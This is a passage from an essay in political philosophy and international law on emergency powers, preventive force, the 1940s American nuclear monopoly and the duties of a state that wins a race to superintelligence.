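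The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected this argument, although Russia won the case. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that the conflict that had begun in 2014 was one. It let Russia define its own security interests, provided it acted in good faith, and decide which measures were necessary to protect them, provided the measures could plausibly do so.

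The panel also held that political or economic differences do not by themselves make an emergency. China could cite this against American chip controls, which it challenged at the WTO in December 2022. Washington could answer that the rivalry is also military. Also in December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency that justified the tariffs. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to an appeals body that had no members left because Washington had blocked new appointments. A strong state can therefore ignore international judges even when they claim the power to review an emergency.

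### Answering for a preventive attack

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes that a government wanting to use preventive force should first sign a contract with a diverse group of states, show its evidence to the UN Security Council, and agree to an impartial evaluation after the action. The evaluators would judge whether its claims had been accurate and its force proportionate, and it would face sanctions if they decided against it. States that had wrongly opposed the action could face sanctions too. If the Security Council blocked the request, the government could take it to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

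Strong states might promise to pay compensation and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose that they hand over assets in advance, an arrangement that the United States and Iran used when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. The Security Council could also agree beforehand to treat votes on the evaluation as procedural votes, which permanent members cannot veto.

If the United States reported that China was months from superintelligence and asked for permission to disable a Chinese training centre, China would veto the request. The coalition of democracies would then have to judge the American evidence. Its members might be sceptical because many would suffer in a war with China, but China would have little reason to accept their verdict.

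The later evaluation would be harder than it was in Iraq, where inspectors could search for weapons and find none. After a strike on a data centre, evaluators could count the chips in the wreckage but could not see what the unfinished model would have become, so they would have to ask whether the claim of an emergency had been reasonable on the evidence at the time. The penalty for wrongly blocking an attack would be even harder to enforce, because if China then gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could protect any country that had taken its side.

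Penalties also have least effect on a state that believes it faces the gravest danger. Let p be the probability it gives to its claim, B what it expects to gain by acting if the claim is true, and F the penalty if the claim is false. A purely self-interested state acts when

p × B > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(B + F).

If the penalty equals the benefit, the state must be more than 50 per cent sure that the emergency is real before it acts. If it values its survival at fifty times the penalty, it will act on a probability of 2 per cent. For a claim about superintelligence, review before the state acts therefore matters far more than the threat of sanctions.

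Matthew Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, doubts that such a review would be reliable. A state considering war has reason to withhold some of what it knows, and a group can make the same mistake as one government. Buchanan suggested excluding states with recent records of serious human rights violations, but Lister points out that this would exclude nearly every state likely to use the scheme, including the United States. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, reports the objection that the reviewers could not bind powerful states without something close to a world sovereign.

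Buchanan replies that powerful states would submit because they want credibility and allies. The two Iraq wars partly support this. Other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 war, which the Security Council had approved. The Council did not approve the 2003 invasion, and in the first months of that war the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost. But this incentive would hardly restrain a government planning a cheap, secret cyberattack, which needs no allies.

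*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to Buchanan and Keohane, makes the more basic objection that they do not show how anyone becomes liable to attack for aggression that others merely expect. Even perfect reviewers could establish only that a forecast of aggression was sound, and that would not answer McMahan's similar objection to preventive war.

### Powers that run out

Ackerman wants emergency powers to end unless increasingly large majorities of legislators vote to renew them. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly about detaining suspects without the usual evidence. Under his proposal, a president could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every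 later extension 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution already has a simpler version, which requires a 60 per cent vote for later renewals.

Under American law, Congress can end a national emergency early by passing a resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

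A claim that China was months from superintelligence would not justify an emergency under Ackerman's rules. He would allow one only after an actual attack, because security services always describe threats as serious and a leader can nearly always find a secret report of some looming danger. He designed his proposal for terrorism, though, which he thinks can kill vast numbers of people without destroying the state. He concedes that much broader powers may be reasonable when the state's existence is threatened, and supporters of racing would say that superintelligence is such a threat. But if officials gain broader powers by calling a danger existential, they have an incentive to call it that, so someone else needs to judge whether it is.

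Congress could drop the requirement of an attack but still require a larger majority for each renewal. Suppose a president announced in early January that China was six months from superintelligence, and suspended safety rules for American companies. By July or August, the six months would be over and the president would need the votes of 80 of the 100 senators to keep the rules suspended. If the breakthrough had not happened, senators could ask why. The president might answer that China was late, but would have to persuade far more people than in January.

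This might work less well in a race with China than Ackerman hopes. He expects a divided legislature to find 80 per cent agreement hard to sustain, but Republicans and Democrats have been nearly unanimous about beating China. An expiry date also cannot undo an irreversible act, so such acts need approval in advance. If a company had used the suspension to release a dangerous model that anyone could download, restoring the rules in August would not bring it back.

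### Secret evidence and short deadlines

Rising majorities would be of little use if legislators saw only what the president chose to show them. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, and require the government to hand over all its documents immediately. The committees would decide what to publish. He accepts that this makes a "permeable sieve", but argues that the opposition would avoid reckless leaks for fear of looking disloyal.

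The risk is greater with AI than with many of the secrets he discusses. News of where the police searched last week soon loses its value, but exposing a source inside a Chinese laboratory could deprive American intelligence of vital information for years. Still, only part of the claim that China is months from superintelligence rests on such sources. They might reveal how many chips a laboratory has or what its newest model can do. Scientists and military experts can debate in public whether such a model would soon lead to superintelligence, whether superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence, and whether sabotage would help. A government could publish its reasoning on these questions and still keep its sources secret.

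Ackerman praises the Senate committee that Harry Truman led in the Second World War to investigate waste in war production. In 1943, its investigators came across a huge secret plant that was part of the Manhattan Project. The secretary of war asked Truman to leave it alone, and Truman agreed, so the committee never asked whether the German bomb programme that had prompted the project was still a danger.

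Outsiders can be as biased as officials. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, led by the historian Richard Pipes, review its secret evidence on the Soviet Union. Most of them already believed that the agency was too complacent, and they concluded that it was. Several of their claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. A review panel needs some members who hope the alarm is false and some who hope it is true.

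Critics of review also object that it is too slow. The International Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's claim of an emergency eight years after Hungary made it. Expert reviews can be much faster. In the same dispute, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube's water into its own canal in October 1992. On 28 October the two governments agreed to send in independent experts, who reported on 23 November. A government that says its rival is months away has time for a review that takes less than four weeks. But the Danube experts arrived after the water had been diverted, so any such panel would have to be set up before a government declares an emergency.

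A month's delay can still do harm if the alarm is true. In the earlier example, 18 alarms were real and better scrutiny removed 12 false ones. Suppose that sabotage stops a real threat 60 per cent of the time if it comes at once, but only 50 per cent after a month's review. The delay would then mean about two fewer successes among the 18 real threats, but 12 fewer attacks on harmless programmes. Skipping the review makes sense only if failing to stop a real threat is more than about seven times as bad as attacking a harmless programme. That may be true of minor sabotage, but it is much harder to believe of an air strike that could start a nuclear war.

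The United States could set up such reviews without Beijing's agreement. Canada's Emergencies Act, an ordinary statute, has separate rules for natural disasters, threats to public order, international crises and war, and Parliament must renew each kind of emergency at fixed intervals. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, with a permanent panel of experts and opposition members who see the secret evidence before the president may do anything irreversible. Locke would still object that the reviewers, all American, were judging their own country's case. Experts from countries outside the race could examine the part of the argument that does not depend on secrets.

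## The American nuclear monopoly and what a monopolist owes

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Supporters of racing want it to hold a similar position in AI, so those years are the closest precedent for what a government does with a lead in a dangerous technology. Today's debate can also draw on the arguments American scientists and officials had then about what the country owed everyone else. Some of them wanted to give up the monopoly.

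The monopoly was smaller than almost anyone knew. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, give these figures for the American stockpile:

| Date | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| January 1946 | about 7 |
| End of 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | more than 100 |

One American war plan of January 1946 assumed that the United States had 196 atomic bombs. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few it actually had. The United States could have destroyed several Soviet cities, but it could not have defeated the Soviet Union, so it never had a decisive strategic advantage. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

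### Telling Moscow first

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, before the bomb existed, and urged them to tell their Soviet ally about the project and open talks on controlling it. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, in which he warned that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he accepted that guarding against secret preparations would mean opening every major industrial and military enterprise to international control. He later argued that the countries that had pioneered the technology should offer openness first, because they had the most valuable information to give.

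Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression, but in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his idea. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which uses the project's British code name, calls for the utmost secrecy and for enquiries into Bohr's activities. That month Roosevelt's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant concluded that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. They recommended free exchange of scientific information under an international body with access to every laboratory and plant, but their proposal never reached the president.

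In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried again. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and Russia, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, probably had its own uranium. A larger arsenal would not make America safe either, because a rival that feared being outgunned might strike first. The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, so that America could say it had the weapon and had not used it.

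Their advice did not depend on trusting Stalin. They wrote that if agreement looked unlikely, the United States had even more reason not to use the bomb on Japan, because using it would start the race, and America should build up its lead first. This part of the report treats the monopoly as something to prolong, which fits awkwardly with the rest. They also wrote that a treaty would need real controls, such as rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of it, because no nation could rely on another's signed promise for its survival.

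Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came late to a similar view. In July 1945 he still hoped to use America's head start to press for political freedom inside the Soviet Union. By 11 September he had decided that such a demand would cause enough resentment to set back the change he wanted. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) proposed going directly to Moscow after talking to the British. The United States would stop work on bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would lock up its existing bombs if all three agreed never to use one without the others' consent. He thought Soviet leaders would not take a debate among many small nations seriously. He also feared that continuing to negotiate with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would spur them to build their own.

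When the cabinet discussed the memorandum ten days later, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call his covenant ill thought out because it had no safeguards or punishments. It would have been worthless as a final settlement, since nobody could have checked whether Soviet work had stopped. It is easier to defend as an opening move, because the impounded bombs would have stayed in the United States and Truman could have taken them out of storage if the talks failed.

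### An authority that owned the uranium

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American proposal. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company, led the committee's expert consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

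The consultants assumed that inspection alone would fail, because an inspector at a government's uranium plant would have to guess what the government meant to do with the product. They wanted an international authority to own all the uranium and run every stage of production that could lead to a bomb. Anyone else doing such work would be breaking the rules, whatever their explanation. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority.

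The consultants also planned for the authority's possible collapse by spreading its plants among many countries, so that no single state would be left with all of them. Other parts of the plan were weaker. It relied heavily on "denaturing" fuel, or mixing it with another form of the same element so that it could not easily explode, but this never proved practical. It left out enforcement because the consultants did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. It also left open whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or pass to the United Nations.

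Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no Security Council veto could block. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and punishments were working. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan had also left the bombs until last, but Baruch made this order harder to accept by putting a survey of the world's uranium near the start, before the United States had given up anything comparable.

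Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban first and controls afterwards.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | International authority owns uranium and dangerous plants | Similar authority, but private companies may mine and refine | States promise not to make, keep or use bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
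| Punishment | Left open | Swift, with no veto | Under each state's own laws, with the veto kept |

The Soviet position then softened a little. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported in July that Gromyko would let the Security Council impose sanctions, though he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. By November Stalin had approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council, where he had a veto. At the end of December 1946 the Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Talks continued into 1948 without result.

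### Why did the plan fail?

Some accounts blame Stalin, who ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the plan and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

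Others blame the plan's terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained in 1946 that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their atomic research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Baruch's fight over the Security Council veto mattered much less, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of how the Council voted. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one, since they expected America to stay far ahead for decades. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

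Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. One was the usual problem with inspections, which in this case would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants. Their conclusion is convincing for 1946, though they admit that historians know far less about the Soviet side. It is less certain for 1944. Stalin ordered the crash programme after Hiroshima, and nobody can know how he would have answered an approach like the one Bohr suggested while the two countries were allies.

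If Stalin would have refused any terms, America's one-sided terms did not cause the arms race, but they may still have been wrong. A debtor who makes no effort to pay is at fault even if his creditor would have torn up the cheque. Truman also could not be sure how Stalin would answer, and a fairer offer would have been the best way to find out.

### Five possible duties

*Disclosure.* Bohr's argument implies that a monopolist should tell others what it has. People have a claim to know about a danger to their lives, and a government that learns of a secret weapon from its spies will distrust the owner's intentions. Despite official secrecy, Soviet spies had reported on the Manhattan Project for years, so Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

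But disclosure can help a rival catch up. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the book helped the Soviet project. Stalin might also have been bolder if he had known that America had about seven bombs. A reasonable duty to disclose would cover what outsiders need to judge the danger: that the weapon exists, roughly what it can do, and what its owner proposes to do about it. It would not cover blueprints or the size of the stockpile.

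*Acceptable terms.* An offer that no government in the rival's position could accept is a demand. One way to test an offer is to ask whether the side making it would accept it if the positions were reversed. The American offer fails this test, because Washington would surely not have let a body full of Soviet allies survey its uranium while the Soviet Union went on making bombs. Gromyko's proposal also fails, because a Soviet government with the only atomic bombs would not have destroyed them within three months on a promise that controls would follow.

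A fair plan would have required sacrifices of similar value from both sides at each stage. *Pravda* asked why the United States should keep making bombs while the controls were being set up. Pausing production during the uranium survey would have met this complaint, and the United States might have given up very little by doing so, since its stockpile grew by only about six bombs between January 1946 and the end of 1947. But hardly anyone in the negotiations knew the stockpile numbers needed to make this argument.

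One objection to this duty is that a ruthless rival may accept only unsafe terms, and a government should not gamble with its people's security to look reasonable. That is a good reason to limit what the monopolist must offer to terms that a cautious government in its rival's place could accept, even if the actual rival rejects them.

*Going first.* Stimson admitted that approaching Moscow might let the Soviets build a bomb a little sooner. He thought the risk worth taking because it mattered less whether they needed four years or twenty than whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded. Let s be the chance that an approach leads to a lasting agreement, V the value of that agreement, m the value of a year's monopoly, and t the number of years of monopoly lost if the approach fails. Then the approach is worthwhile if

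s × V > (1 − s) × m × t.

Suppose an agreement is worth 20 times as much as a year's monopoly. If a failed approach to other countries would shorten the monopoly by one year, it is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above about 5 per cent. If failure would end a monopoly that would otherwise last 50 years, the chance has to be above 71 per cent. Bohr, Franck and Stimson all believed that other countries would soon have the bomb, so their advice looks prudent as well as generous. A state with a permanent lead in AI would have a much weaker selfish reason to make the first approach. Its duty to do so would then have to rest on other countries' claim not to be dominated, which becomes stronger as the monopoly becomes more complete.

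The stronger side usually has more room to take a risk, but America's advantage in 1946 was narrower than its nuclear monopoly suggests. The Soviet army had 175 divisions, and American officials relied on the bomb to balance it after sending most of their soldiers home. If the risk had turned out badly, western Europeans would probably have suffered first. The duty to take such risks is therefore most plausible for steps the monopolist can reverse, such as impounding bombs or pausing production, and weakest for destroying weapons before any controls exist.

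A monopolist should not use its weapon to coerce other countries. Churchill hoped that the bomb would keep the Soviet Union in check and let America and Britain dominate world affairs. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, began with a similar hope, but by the end of 1945 he had found that the bomb was not winning him concessions and had turned to cooperation. Threats also give other countries a reason to get the weapon for themselves.

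The case for coercion is stronger when the aim is good. Stimson had wanted to use the bomb to win personal liberty for Soviet citizens, whose government held huge numbers of people in labour camps. He gave up the idea because he thought it would fail, which doesn't show that it was wrong. But Gädeke's objection to benevolent domination applies, because the monopolist would be the only judge of when its pressure was doing others good.

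A harder case is using threats to bring the weapon itself under control, as Russell wanted. If that prevented a nuclear war, it might be justified as a lesser evil. But a government that signed a treaty under threat of atomic attack would have a strong reason to cheat. Threatening to respond to an invasion of western Europe was different, because it required the Soviet Union only to stay where it was. A ban on coercion should therefore allow deterrence.

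General Groves told Congress in January 1946 that without an enforceable ban on atomic weapons, America and its allies must have "exclusive supremacy". He tried to corner the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that an American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of world output. The effort failed because the Soviet Union had more uranium than he believed.

Groves's aim made some sense. After the monopoly ended, the number of nuclear weapons passed 10,000 within a decade, and Britain, France and China built their own. A world with one nuclear power might have been safer, but everyone else would have had to trust that power indefinitely. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have avoided this by putting atomic weapons under a single international authority. On this view, a monopolist has a duty to transfer control to such an authority, and spreading the weapon to more countries would not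 fulfil that duty.

A monopolist can answer that no trustworthy international body exists. The Soviets had the same worry, and one of their scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, expected that any such authority would in practice be American. Waiting for a body that both sides trust may be reasonable for a time, but a state that cites the lack of one to justify keeping its monopoly has an obligation to help create it.

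### What carries over to AI

These duties all assume that the government controls the technology. Private companies develop most AI, and several share the American lead, so Washington could not disclose or pause much without first passing laws that bind them. International bodies are also poorly suited to the task. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that organisations like the United Nations often resist letting private companies take part directly.

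AI has no equivalent of uranium. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that nuclear technology uses specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Advanced chips are the closest substitute, but businesses everywhere use them, and a chip keeps no record of what it has computed. One Acheson–Lilienthal idea might still apply, which is to let only an international authority carry out the most dangerous work. If the largest training runs were reserved for such an authority, any other run of that size would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. This would work only while such runs remained large enough to find.

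Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Knowing the physics did not give the Soviet Union a weapon, because it still had to build reactors and factories. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who steals it and has enough chips can use it almost at once. A duty to disclose therefore cannot mean handing over the model, though it could cover what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Easy copying also undermines the plan to spread facilities among many countries. Baruch estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants would need up to 12 months to make a bomb, which would give other countries some time to react. They might have no time if a state seized a data centre holding the finished model.

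Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. The Soviet Union could therefore stop worrying about American numbers long before it matched them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would similarly stop mattering. If there is none, a country that comes second might never feel safe, and a leader that gave up its lead would lose far more than the United States would have in 1946.

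A country with an AI monopoly might also have much less time to act than the United States had after Hiroshima. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee finished its report more than seven months after the bombing, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission did not vote until nine months after that. The average American lead over China in AI is only about seven months. If progress became abrupt, a monopoly might appear and become unbreakable before a committee could write such a report.

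This strengthens Bohr's case for negotiating before the technology exists. An American government that is unsure of winning has some reason to want generous treatment for the loser, since the loser might be America. That reason disappears once it has won. But an early agreement has to deal with a danger that nobody has seen, because AI has caused nothing comparable to the destruction of Hiroshima, which the diplomats of 1946 had seen in photographs.

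### Joint projects

Some researchers would avoid a national monopoly by building advanced AI jointly from the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions a 2024 proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues that explicitly revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people would use AGI mainly for business, so the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN are less useful models than Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global system of commercial communications satellites.

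The United States led the world in satellite technology when it helped to found Intelsat in 1964, and began with about 61 per cent of the votes. A later agreement limited every member to 40 per cent, so the United States gave up its majority, although it kept great influence and profited from the system. This is encouraging evidence that a leader will sometimes share control, but communications satellites could not be used to disarm anyone. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation.

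Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* puts most weight on securing a monopoly on AGI development and limiting the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A temporary monopoly would let the project slow down to work on safety without a competitor overtaking it. In Forethought's tentative design, a small group of democracies would found the project, and votes would depend on each country's ownership share. The United States would hold 52 per cent. Members would share control of the chips and the trained models, and nobody would be allowed to train a frontier model outside the project.

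An American share of 52 per cent might persuade Washington to join, but it would also let the United States win every vote that needs a simple majority. If important decisions required two-thirds, the United States would need about 15 more percentage points from its partners, and they could block it by voting together. The partners' best protection might be to spread the data centres that run the models across several countries. A president who ignored a vote would then lose access to some of the data centres, but not to any copies of the models already in the United States.

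More partners also means more people who could leak or steal the technology. One reader commenting online on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology spreading from a multilateral project, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. The Manhattan Project had the same problem on a smaller scale when Klaus Fuchs, who joined with the British team, passed its secrets to Moscow.

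A consortium might also be harder for outsiders to resist. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that other countries could restrain a single leading state by threatening war or cutting off chipmaking equipment, and might force it to share its models. A coalition that included every important chip supplier would be far less vulnerable to such pressure. China would then face a stronger monopolist than the United States alone. It would also have less of a voice than Baruch offered Stalin, since the Soviet Union would at least have belonged to the organisation that controlled the bomb. Forethought wants to give non-members incentives to cooperate, but a ban on training frontier models outside the project would bind China only if it agreed or was forced to comply. The proposal does badly if the two sides are swapped, because the United States would never accept such a ban from a Chinese-led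 group that excluded it.

Less ambitious measures may be easier to agree on. After the Commission dissolved in 1952, governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) takes this as a sign that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible for superintelligence than a single powerful authority. The agency's inspectors have made it harder for countries to use civilian reactors for secret weapons programmes, but they have never made a nuclear power give up its bombs.

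## What limits bind a state that has won

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, so we don't know what the United States would have done with a permanent one. A state that won a race to superintelligence might never lose its advantage. The closest guide to its duties is jus post bellum, the part of just war theory about how wars end. Philosophers were slow to study parts of it. Fabre (2012) remarked in an Oxford lecture on military occupation that hardly anyone in the philosophy of war talked about the topic.

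### What a victor may demand

Kant is stricter with victors than most later writers. In *The Science of Right* he argues that independent states cannot punish one another, because punishment requires a superior and a subject. A conqueror therefore may not turn the defeated country into a colony or enslave its people. He may not even charge it for the cost of the war, since that would treat the war as a crime. Kant also says a state may not use war to gain so much power that it threatens others. If that rule also applies to an AI race, a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage breaks it.

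Kant has a harsher rule for an "unjust enemy", a state whose declared principles would make peace impossible if every state followed them. Other states may join forces to take away its power to do harm. They may not divide up its territory, because its people keep the right to form a state, though under a new constitution less inclined to war.

Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* also limits what victors may aim at, because even an enemy nation has a right to go on existing and, except in extreme cases, to govern itself. His one clear exception is Nazi Germany, where the danger lay in the nature of the regime. Bass's *Jus Post Bellum* turns these limits into a general presumption against remaking a defeated state. A victor may disarm it, and perhaps adjust a border, to prevent another war, but may not install a puppet government or rebuild the country for its own profit. If the defeated state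 was genocidal, however, Bass thinks the victor has a duty to reconstruct it.

The philosopher Larry May lists six principles for the aftermath of war: rebuilding, retribution, reconciliation, restitution, reparation and proportionality. Drawing on Grotius, he argues that victors should often take less than they are owed, because insisting on every right can prevent a lasting peace. In *Cosmopolitan Peace*, Fabre (2016) defends occupation forces and temporary foreign administrations. Her theory starts from individuals and, as Kocsis (2017) explains in a review of the book, she values sovereignty only as a means of meeting obligations to people wherever they live. She can therefore justify temporary foreign control more easily than Walzer can. But she also holds that people must be able to choose and revise their own idea of a good life, which would be difficult under a ruler they could never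 remove.

### Germany and Japan

Modern law forbids a victor to annex land it has conquered. When Iraq declared in August 1990 that Kuwait was part of its territory, the UN Security Council pronounced the annexation void the next day. An occupying army may administer foreign land, but under the Hague Regulations of 1907 it must restore public order and respect the existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". It may not make the inhabitants swear allegiance, confiscate private property, or run down the value of public farms and forests.

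*The Functional Beginning of Belligerent Occupation* points out that an occupier's duties to keep order and respect local law are not absolute. According to *Preoccupied with occupation*, many occupying powers and scholars have tried to justify exceptions to the ban on changing local law.

The Allies changed almost everything about how Germany and Japan were governed. In June 1945 the four occupying powers assumed supreme authority over Germany but declared that they were not annexing it. They repealed Nazi laws and abolished the state of Prussia. In Japan, American officials largely wrote a new constitution. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli policy institute with its own interest in how the law defines occupation, reports a prevailing opinion that neither country was legally occupied. One common explanation is that the German state had ceased to function and Japan had accepted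 Allied authority when it surrendered. If that is right, the rules that protect a defeated people do not apply after the most complete victories, which is a bad precedent for a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Orend, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Germany and Japan as evidence that outsiders can replace a regime while respecting people's rights. He estimates that success takes eight to 12 years. The occupation of Japan formally ended in 1952, and West Germany became largely sovereign in 1955. But only part of the record supports him, because the United States governed Okinawa until 1972 and the Soviet Union dominated East Germany until 1989.

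In *The Aftermath of War*, Walzer gives a test for such control. The occupier must create a government that could order it to leave, and must leave if asked. It may not claim permanent military bases, or economic privileges that other states lack. He defends Japan's constitution, including an article on the equality of the sexes that had no basis in Japanese political culture, because it set up a democracy and the Japanese could amend it. Walzer had earlier denied that the Allies had any right to conquer and remake Japan. The two views are compatible because, as McMahan points out, the principles that justify an occupation differ from those that govern its conduct.

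### Victory without a war

An AI race could end with one state holding a decisive strategic advantage, without any aggressor, surrender or treaty. Orend tested his principles on real wars in *Justice after War* (2002), including the Gulf War and Kosovo. Several of those principles do not apply if there was no war.

| Orend's principle | After a just war | After a race without a war |
|---|---|---|
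| Proportionate and public terms | The settlement is measured and open | Still applies, though the winner would be announcing its own terms |
| Vindication of rights | The settlement secures the rights whose violation caused the war | No such violation, but everyone's existing rights remain |
| Discrimination | Civilians escape punitive measures | Covers the losers' soldiers and leaders too, since they attacked nobody |
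| Punishment of leaders | Courts try those responsible for aggression | Lapses |
| Punishment of soldiers | Courts try war criminals on all sides | Lapses, though saboteurs may have committed ordinary crimes |
| Compensation | The aggressor pays | The losers owe nothing, and the winner may owe them for the risks it imposed |
| Rehabilitation | Victors may reform a regime in proportion to its depravity | Lapses, because losing a race is no evidence of depravity |

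Most of the limits on a victor in war also apply to a state that wins an AI race, but that state does not gain the powers that come from an enemy's guilt. Germany lost its independence for a time because of what its government had done, whereas a country such as Brazil would have done nothing except fall behind in the race.

Lazar's *Scepticism about Jus Post Bellum* gives a reason to think that moral limits bind a winner even if there was no war. Lazar regards war as a state of exception that overrides some of the most basic moral restrictions. When it ends, people should again draw on the full range of moral reasons, and put relief of suffering and a lasting peace ahead of settling scores. In related work, Lazar calls for a broader ethics of peacebuilding. On this view, a state that wins without a war has more obligations than a victorious army has in wartime, because its ordinary obligations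 were never suspended.

A larger gap in the law is that the Hague rules on occupation cover only territory under the authority of a hostile army. They would not bind a state that could switch off any country's power stations from home, because it would not be occupying anything. The UN Charter would still forbid it to threaten force, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by such a threat. A settlement the winner dictated this way would therefore have no legal force, though frightened governments might obey it.

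### Disarming every rival

Suppose the winner finds that its AI can disable every other country's nuclear weapons without killing anyone or risking retaliation. The case for doing so is serious. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such war in the next 50 years is about 22 per cent. Disarming the other countries would destroy only hardware and remove most of that danger.

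Countries that lost their weapons would also lose the protection those weapons gave them. Pakistan, for example, relies on its nuclear arsenal to offset India's larger army. Walzer observes that people who do good acquire more obligations than people who do nothing. When Vietnam invaded Cambodia and stopped the Khmer Rouge's mass murder, it became responsible for setting up a decent government there, while China, which had only watched, did not. By the same reasoning, a state that disarmed Pakistan would be obliged to protect it.

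Lazar denies that a rescuer must carry such burdens alone. A swimmer who has brought a drowning child almost to the shore can demand that the people on the beach wade out and help. But other states could help protect the disarmed countries only if they kept some forces and had a say in their use.

The winner may also not need to act at once. If it can disarm its rivals without harm whenever it likes, it can wait until one of them prepares an attack and then disable the weapons involved. That would be close to the pre-emption Walzer allows. Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, and the winner can stop 99 attacks out of 100. Over 20 years, the chance of a successful attack is then about 0.2 per cent.

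The winner has the best reason to act quickly if its ability to disarm its rivals will not last. If rivals would learn to protect their weapons within three years, a winner that waited would then face 17 years at a 1 per cent annual risk of attack, or roughly a 16 per cent chance overall. But disarming them today would help only until they rebuilt, and the winner would have to control everyone else indefinitely to prevent that.

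A state that wanted to end the danger of nuclear war would scrap its own bombs too. It could not claim to need them to deter cheats, because by assumption it could disable a cheat's weapons. If it kept them, other countries would have good reason to think it wanted supremacy.

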